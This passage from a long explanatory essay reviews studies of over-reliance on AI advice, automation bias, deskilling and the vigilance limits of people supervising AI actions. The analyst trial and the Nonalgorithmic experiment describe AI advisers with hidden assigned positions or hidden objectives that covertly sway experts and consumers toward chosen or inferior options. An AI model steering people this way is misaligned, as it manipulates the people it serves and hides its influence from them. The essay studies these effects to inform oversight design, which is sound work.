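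The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait half a minute. Participants also tended to do worse on wrong advice when they liked and trusted the system more. An employer that chooses a tool by user satisfaction may therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the designs significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

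In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had each of their 400 participants answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars before seeing any advice. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model, and answered again. Some received plain advice, while others received it with a disclaimer, with highlighting on the words the model was least certain of, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it.

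These aids reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, good and bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. The implied answers helped people keep their own correct answers in both tasks but took significantly longer to work through. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

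Recording one's own view first is still worthwhile, because it exposes disagreements with the tool and makes it possible to measure how much the person relies on it. But a disagreement improves the decision only if the person can find out which view is right. Neither experiment gave participants independent evidence to check, whereas the bakery's lawyer had a court database and her client's emails.

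### Explanations help when they make checking cheaper

Many AI tools explain their answers, on the theory that a bad explanation will expose a bad answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. Whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters much less for a single decision.

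Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let the person verify the AI's answer. It might, for instance, highlight the words that most influenced the AI's verdict on a film review. In 21 of those 24, the pair did not do better than the better partner alone. In the other three it did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, the pair did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, already knowing the results.

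One of those five comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which tested the idea directly in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it gave an explanation, it highlighted a path, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

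The researchers reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. In small mazes, solving the puzzle takes no more effort than checking the path, so an explanation saves no effort. Consistent with this, highlighted paths made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the exit unaided is hard.

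Showing the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

This suggests that over-reliance is less a fixed human weakness than a response to the effort of checking. However, a maze solution is unusually easy to check because anyone can see when a path goes through a wall, whereas errors in most professional advice are less obvious.

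### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models can give fluent explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

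| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful aid should. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit.

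The links were real and mostly accurate, which users can't take for granted, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. The links may not account for the whole gap, because people who click may be more careful anyway.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Agreement with wrong answers was 70% when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83% when it did not. Looking for contradictions takes little effort, but it can't catch an explanation that is consistent and false, so it would have missed the other nine.

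Another approach is to have the model argue both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had to judge the answers from what they saw. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

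People shown only the answer accepted 54% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. Adding an argument in favour raised these figures to 58% and 74%. Compared with the answer alone, arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 47% and raised acceptance of right ones to 68%.

That is promising but weak evidence, because with only 25 people in each group, a seven-point difference could easily be chance. The figures also don't clearly support Palod and colleagues' other conclusion, that the model's reasoning persuades people without informing them. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 54% of the wrong answers, the same as with no explanation, and 75% of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 60%, the same as for the group who saw both sides.

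The bakery's lawyer can ask the tool for the seller's best case. This may give her a point to look up, but an argument from the same tool is not independent evidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work in which questions that made users reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims.

### What if nobody can check the answer?

The lawyer can check some of the draft's claims in minutes, such as whether a court decision exists or whether clause 9 mentions 30 days. These checks mainly require that someone actually does them. But even an easy check may disprove the reasoning for a conclusion without disproving the conclusion itself. In the maze, a path through a wall proves that the explanation is wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit. Likewise, finding that the third decision is irrelevant discredits the citation but doesn't show that the bakery can't cancel.

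Other outputs take a lot of work to check. To confirm that the law favours the bakery, the lawyer has to read the decisions and search for others that go against it, which can take as long as writing the analysis herself. Judging by the maze experiments, people will often skip such a check. A better design can reduce the work, for example by placing the exact passage from a decision beside the claim it supports.

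It also helps to show the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. Showing only the path to the recommended exit proves little, because the person would still have to find the other two routes. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would make the answer easy to verify. Similarly, a legal draft that set out the strongest grounds for cancelling, for waiting and for renegotiating would let the lawyer compare them.

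The third kind of output is a judgement call with no single right answer. The bakery may be entitled to cancel, but it may be wiser to keep a supplier it will need next year. Two competent lawyers could give different advice, and no database would show which was right. Psychologists call such tasks judgemental and distinguish them from intellective tasks, where someone who has the answer can show the others that it is correct.

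Predictions are also hard to grade because they can prove wrong through bad luck. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical files, for whom an AI makes the same favourable prediction. One repays and the other defaults. If we grade by outcome, the loan officer relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and too much in the second, even though she had no way to know which applicant would default. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and deferring is appropriate even in the rare case when the system is wrong.

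This is a fairer way to judge a single decision, but it requires credible estimates of how accurate the person and the AI each are on that type of case. It also can't show whether the human check adds anything. A lawyer who accepted all 100 drafts because the tool is usually better than she is might be relying on it sensibly, but she would catch none of its ten errors. To find out what the check contributes, an employer still has to count errors over many cases.

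Judgement calls have no list of errors to count, but the lawyer can still verify the facts behind the recommendation, look for missing options and record which considerations decided the matter. The tool can make this easier by presenting evidence without recommending a decision. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests that this approach may also reduce over-reliance. The firm can also measure how much the tool influences its staff. It could give the same file to 20 lawyers and let half of them read the draft before forming a view. If eight of those ten advise cancelling and only three of the other ten do, the draft is influencing the advice, and the partners can ask whether its reasons deserve that much weight.

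## How well do professionals evaluate AI advice, and does using it reduce their skill?

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, which reports a larger experiment on the same principle as the law firm's comparison of its lawyers. The experiment tested the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

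### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 analysts who practise causal inference, which means estimating what a programme achieved even when no experiment was run. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board must decide whether to extend a subsidised advisory service for members to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4%.

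The board had not said how to measure productivity, and the analysts had three other choices to make before they could produce an estimate. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between farms that enrolled and farms that did not | Compare the farms' levels of productivity, with statistical adjustments |
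| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the choice can determine the answer. Suppose the service raises a farm's yield per hectare by 5% and its operating costs by 3%. The 5% gain is enough for the board, but yield per dollar spent rises by only about 2%, which is too little.

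For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each of these decisions and on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned position.

Participants in the study by Herdagdelen and colleagues sided with the agent in 86% of their choices across the four analytical decisions. We can't conclude that the agent determined 86% of the choices, because a coin flip set which option it favoured, and half would have matched even if it had no influence. If the agent determined 72% of the choices and half of the other 28% matched by chance, the total would be 86%. This agrees with the study's own estimate that an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen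 when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. Writing down one's own view first may therefore do little to help a person resist the agent's advice.

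The agent had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent supported it, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With so few analysts, the data are compatible with no effect or with one nearly twice as large. The agent's lean also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was not significant either.

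The agent could still have steered the recommendation indirectly, through the choices that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

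That last figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because people who explain a choice normally give their reasons without saying who suggested them. An analyst who got a good argument from a colleague might not mention the colleague either. But the board still can't tell from a signed, well-argued justification whether the analyst reached the judgement independently.

### Was following the agent a mistake?

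Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent every time made no error. The analysts also knew the statistics but not the farming business, and may have had no opinion about weighting farms until the agent offered one, so it was sensible to accept a reasonable suggestion. The trial measured the agent's influence but not how many wrong suggestions the same analysts would have caught.

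The agent was also more one-sided than an ordinary one because it was instructed to argue for one option. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. KIberblick reports that even with no assigned position, the agent still favored certain options, choosing the same five in 91% of runs. If a hundred consultancies used that agent, many of their analyses would agree, and a reader could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

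The trial also has smaller limitations. It used one task with synthetic data, just under a third of the analysts had at most two years of analysis experience, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. None of these could easily produce a 72-point effect, but the size might differ for analysts who are working on their own company's data and have a reputation to protect.

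### The same advice can improve the work

According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses by a group that worked without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those by analysts who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

However, this part of the trial was not randomised. According to another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 11 of the 61 recruited analysts chose to work without AI. The 55% is therefore six flawed analyses out of 11, and the 6% is three out of 50. People who turn down an agent may differ from those who accept it in skill, care or familiarity with the software. The agent probably prevented some coding mistakes, but we can't tell how many from this comparison.

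*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites other studies that also found gains. AI assistants helped call-centre staff resolve 15% more issues and consultants complete 12% more tasks, and less experienced workers tended to benefit most. Small businesses in Kenya were an exception. Advice from the language model GPT-4 improved results for owners who were already doing well and worsened them for owners who were not. Business advice is harder to check than a call-centre reply, so the stronger owners may have been better at picking out the good suggestions.

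An agent can therefore reduce the number of flawed analyses while still making most of the judgement calls. An employer who measures only flaws will not notice how much the agent influences the analyses.

### When the advice is wrong

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which indicates how suspicious an image looks and what should happen next. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

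| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong. The figures don't show how the same radiologists would have graded the images without AI. The very experienced group also had only five radiologists, so its 46% accuracy with wrong suggestions is a rough estimate.

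Doctors showed a similar weakness when using a language model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of them received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

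Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 85%, and those with the faulty set averaged 73%. The 73% average includes three cases in which the faulty set gave good advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 points on the affected cases.

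The trial had no group without AI, so some of that gap may come from AI helping the first group rather than harming the second. It also didn't compare trained doctors with untrained ones, so the training may have prevented a larger loss. The training clearly didn't fully protect the doctors, though, and most people who use AI at work have had much less than 20 hours of instruction.

People may not notice afterwards that the advice was bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two kinds of adviser had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer one roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called these advisers helpful.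 The participants were consumers making hypothetical choices, whereas a doctor may later learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Without that feedback, her impression of the tool is poor evidence of its quality.

### Does expertise protect?

The mammography trial suggests that expertise reduces the influence of AI advice to some extent. In the coin-flip trial, neither research experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, but with 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The difference between the tasks could also explain the results. A radiologist can recognise a wrong grade because she knows what the image should look like, whereas an analyst who receives a good argument for one of two defensible options has no error to recognise.

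*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) makes a related distinction between spotting an AI's errors and noticing its influence. A neuroscientist can tell when an AI's comment on her grant proposal gets the science wrong, but she will find it harder to notice that the comments have changed which problems she thinks about. This can happen even if she rejects every suggestion. Requarth describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued homes after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly attributed their valuations to the property and their own judgement.

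That experiment did not involve AI, but Requarth also cites one on older software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. Among 50 professional readers, the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. Six readers are too few to settle much, but their results show that a tool can harm the performance of the people who least need it. A reader who would have found a cancer alone gains nothing when the software marks it correctly, and she can miss it if the software leaves it unmarked and this reassures her.

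Knowledge of AI seems to be a poor substitute for knowledge of the subject. In another study Requarth cites, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance and less accurate in judging it. In Anthropic's data on how people use Claude Code, experts in the field of the task succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, but coding skill did not have the same effect. Experts may also choose different tasks, so usage data can't isolate the effect of their knowledge.

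Experts seem to get some of this protection by working more slowly. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals with varying data science experience as they used the same AI agent on the same hiring assessment from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they completed less. An employer that judges analysts by how much they finish would therefore penalise experts for checking the agent's work.

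### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Professionals also need practice to keep their skills. If AI takes over the work that builds or preserves a skill, the next generation of reviewers may catch fewer errors than this one. Lisanne Bainbridge made that argument about industrial automation in 1983, and researchers have begun to test it with AI.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had got used to such software worked without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced the software at the end of 2021.

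The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

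*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats the colonoscopy study as the most direct evidence that relying on AI erodes skill, but concedes that the evidence from different fields is "convergent rather than conclusive". The study's main problem is that nobody randomly assigned doctors to become used to AI. The centres did decide at random, by date, which later colonoscopies would use the software, but that doesn't make the earlier period comparable with the later one. Anything else that changed at the end of 2021 could also have lowered detection.

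Workload is one possible explanation. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, 734 of them with AI. If the doctors were busier, they may have been more tired or hurried. They also found adenomas in 25.3% of the AI-assisted colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI. Either the loss of skill was so large that the software could not make up for it, or something else had made adenomas harder to find or less common among the patients.

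Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but searched less actively without the software because they had become used to waiting for its mark. This habit would matter just as much to the patient, but it might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. A better study would introduce the software at only some centres, chosen at random, and test all the doctors without it at regular intervals.

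### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin did assign people at random, but they studied how people acquire a skill rather than how they lose one. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request, and the others worked without one. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz on it without AI.

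The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is statistically significant and fairly large on either figure. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

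The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. This is the most worrying result if these programmers are expected to supervise AI later. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned to debug by making more errors and fixing them alone. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, but it is consistent with the screen recordings, which show the unaided programmers running into more errors.

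The recordings also show large differences among the people who used AI. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of them into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
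| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. These scores don't establish that asking for explanations is enough to protect learning, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The two people who scored 86% are too few to support a conclusion.

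The experiment has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably discouraged the AI users from stopping to learn. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The unaided group scored higher at every level of experience.

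The assistant was also a chat window running GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models programmers use now. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they plausibly expect the loss to be greater with them, because a person who no longer has to compose questions will think even less about the task.

Programmers often report the opposite effect. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI had newly made possible for them. About 37% described work they couldn't have done before, and some said they had learned new skills along the way. These accounts are compatible with the experiment, because a developer who would never have tried Trio without an assistant learns something from using it with one, even if she would have learned more by struggling through it alone. But the survey asked developers what they had gained without testing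 them, and completing a task with AI can easily feel like having learned how to do it.

### Does regular practice without AI help?

If people lose skills because they stop using them, doing some of their work without AI could help. The evidence for this is mostly indirect and doesn't show how much practice a person needs.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

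This suggests that operators should practise the judgement as well as the action. If the control room operator sends switching commands by hand once a month but copies them from the software's plan, she would be practising the part she is least likely to forget. She would learn more by diagnosing the overload and choosing a plan herself, then comparing it with the software's and simulating both.

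The colonoscopy study is less encouraging about unaided practice. After the software arrived, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, it happened even though they did far more unaided work than most employers would schedule. Unaided work may help only when people find out what they missed, which doctors usually don't after a colonoscopy. Or the fall may have had another cause, in which case the study gives no reason to prescribe practice.

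Practice can also restore a skill after it has faded. Margondai and colleagues cite a century of memory research showing that people relearn faster than they first learned. Faster relearning helps a lawyer who has a week to review contract law, but it is of little use to a pilot or grid operator who has to take over within seconds, so people in those jobs need to practise before the skill fades.

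Competitive programming provides evidence over a longer period. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked these users to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The patterns are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to add to their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. Since the users chose their own habits, this doesn't prove that practice made the difference. It does suggest that supervised tests without AI are useful, because two programmers can submit equally good assisted work and differ greatly in what they can do alone.

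An employer would have to supervise the practice as well. In their first pilot study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, they explicitly warned participants against it, and about a quarter still used it. They solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. A company that asks its staff to log four unaided hours a month and checks only the log could easily record practice that never took place.

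## Why does passive monitoring fail?

An operator who has kept all her skills can still miss a fault because she was not paying attention when it happened. The risk is greatest in the supervisory role. If the AI seldom fails, she spends nearly all her time watching it work correctly, and people are bad at staying alert for rare faults even when they are well trained and know what to look for.

### Two hours watching a clock

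In 1943, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, they watched a screen for small blips. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the operators were extensively trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the job in a laboratory and published his first results in 1948. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes volunteers watching a clock hand move in regular steps across a plain white background and looking for an occasional double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 per half-hour, or roughly one movement in 150 if the hand moved every second. Each session lasted two hours.

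People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In an early experiment, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Many later experiments also found the decrement, and in most of them at least half of the loss came within the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth reduced or removed the decline with a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so an employer whose only safeguard is an instruction to stay alert should expect little from it.

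Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at monitoring over time. An operator may become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal (a loss of sensitivity), demand more evidence before she reports anything (a stricter criterion), or stop looking for a few moments (a lapse). The cause matters because a better display won't help an operator who saw the fault but hesitated to report it, or one who wasn't paying attention.

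Early experiments gave conflicting results. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them, but in 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this loss was a statistical illusion. In many experiments, people give almost no false alarms. If they become stricter about what they report, their false alarms can't fall much further, so only their hits fall, which looks the same as a loss of sensitivity.

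Their critics replied that they had ignored much of the earlier research. A 2021 experiment then found evidence of lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. But when another group applied the same method to a larger data set, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that sensitivity probably falls in some tasks, and that no single theory explains every result.

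A stricter criterion for reporting signals may be reasonable. An analysis of 30 studies suggested that volunteers start by expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the true rate. If so, the decline partly reflects learning. It is still a problem for employers, because a supervisor who has spent a year with a reliable system already knows that faults are rare and may begin her shift as strict as the volunteers were at the end of theirs.

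Time on watch affects detection less in some jobs than in others. In several experiments from the 1960s, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline in detection, but they missed many signals throughout. A supervisor whose detection rate stays steady all day may therefore have been missing faults from the start.

### Rare faults

The rarity of faults is itself a problem, even when the operator can look for as long as she likes. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

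Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searches for rare targets. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated. Expertise made no reliable difference. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible to the effect.

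The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. This makes sense because when targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues note that many real jobs provide no such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the problem. But an operator who watches one switching plan after another work as intended gets similar feedback.

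Fleck and Mitroff questioned whether people really overlook rare targets. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools. People with the key missed 27% at first but only 10% after their corrections. They had often noticed the tool just after pressing "absent".

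This result suggests that an undo button or a short delay could catch many errors when people make rapid decisions. It applies less well to slow work. The participants took less than three seconds per image on average, while Fleck and Mitroff estimate that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. A supervisor also can't always take back an approval, because the AI may already have acted on it.

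*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The researchers asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls, and stopped them after a quarter of the images to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets. The evidence is suggestive, but the researchers could not control whether people's minds wandered, and the rare targets appeared in 10% of the images, far more often than faults occur in a reliable system.

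Detection can get much worse when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals and nobody's safety was at stake, so the exact figures may not carry over to a workplace.

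Detection seems to depend on how often each kind of item appears. If an AI system makes a mistake in one of every 500 actions, and its mistakes are of ten equally common kinds, the supervisor encounters each kind only once in 5,000 actions. She may be good at recognising familiar kinds and still miss one she has never seen.

### The arithmetic of a rare fault

Suppose an AI system carries out 1,000 actions, two of which are faulty, and a supervisor can stop each action before it takes effect. She stops 80% of faulty actions and 5% of sound ones. Few of the people in the experiments above did as well with very rare targets. Even so, on average she catches 1.6 of the two faults and stops about 50 sound actions, so only about 3% of her stops are justified.

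After a few weeks of this, she or her manager will want fewer needless stops. If she gets no better at telling good actions from bad, she can reduce them only by demanding stronger evidence, and then she will miss more faults. Signal detection theory shows how many more. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For 50%, z is 0. For 80% it is 0.84, and for 5% it is −1.64. The supervisor's d′ is therefore 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49.

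If she cuts her false-alarm rate to 0.5% (z = −2.58) and d′ stays at 2.49, the z of her hit rate is 2.49 − 2.58 = −0.09, which gives a hit rate of about 46%.

| Average per 1,000 actions | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions stopped | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Faulty actions missed | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Sound actions stopped | 50 | 5 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 3% | 16% |

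She now misses more than half of the faults, and five out of six stops are still unnecessary. Working harder at the same screen won't solve the problem unless it raises d′. To catch 80% of faults and have half of her stops be justified, she would need a false-alarm rate of 0.16% and a d′ of about 3.8.

The stricter setting saves about 45 needless stops but lets through an extra two thirds of a fault on average, so it is worse only if a missed fault does more than about 67 times as much harm as a needless stop. A supervisor of software that sorts invoices may therefore be right to become stricter, but a control room supervisor would almost certainly be wrong to do so, because a missed fault there can black out a city.

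These numbers are not extreme. In North America, screening finds about three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. But a radiologist reading screening images is only looking for cancer, while someone supervising AI often has other work to do.

### When the automation is steadily reliable

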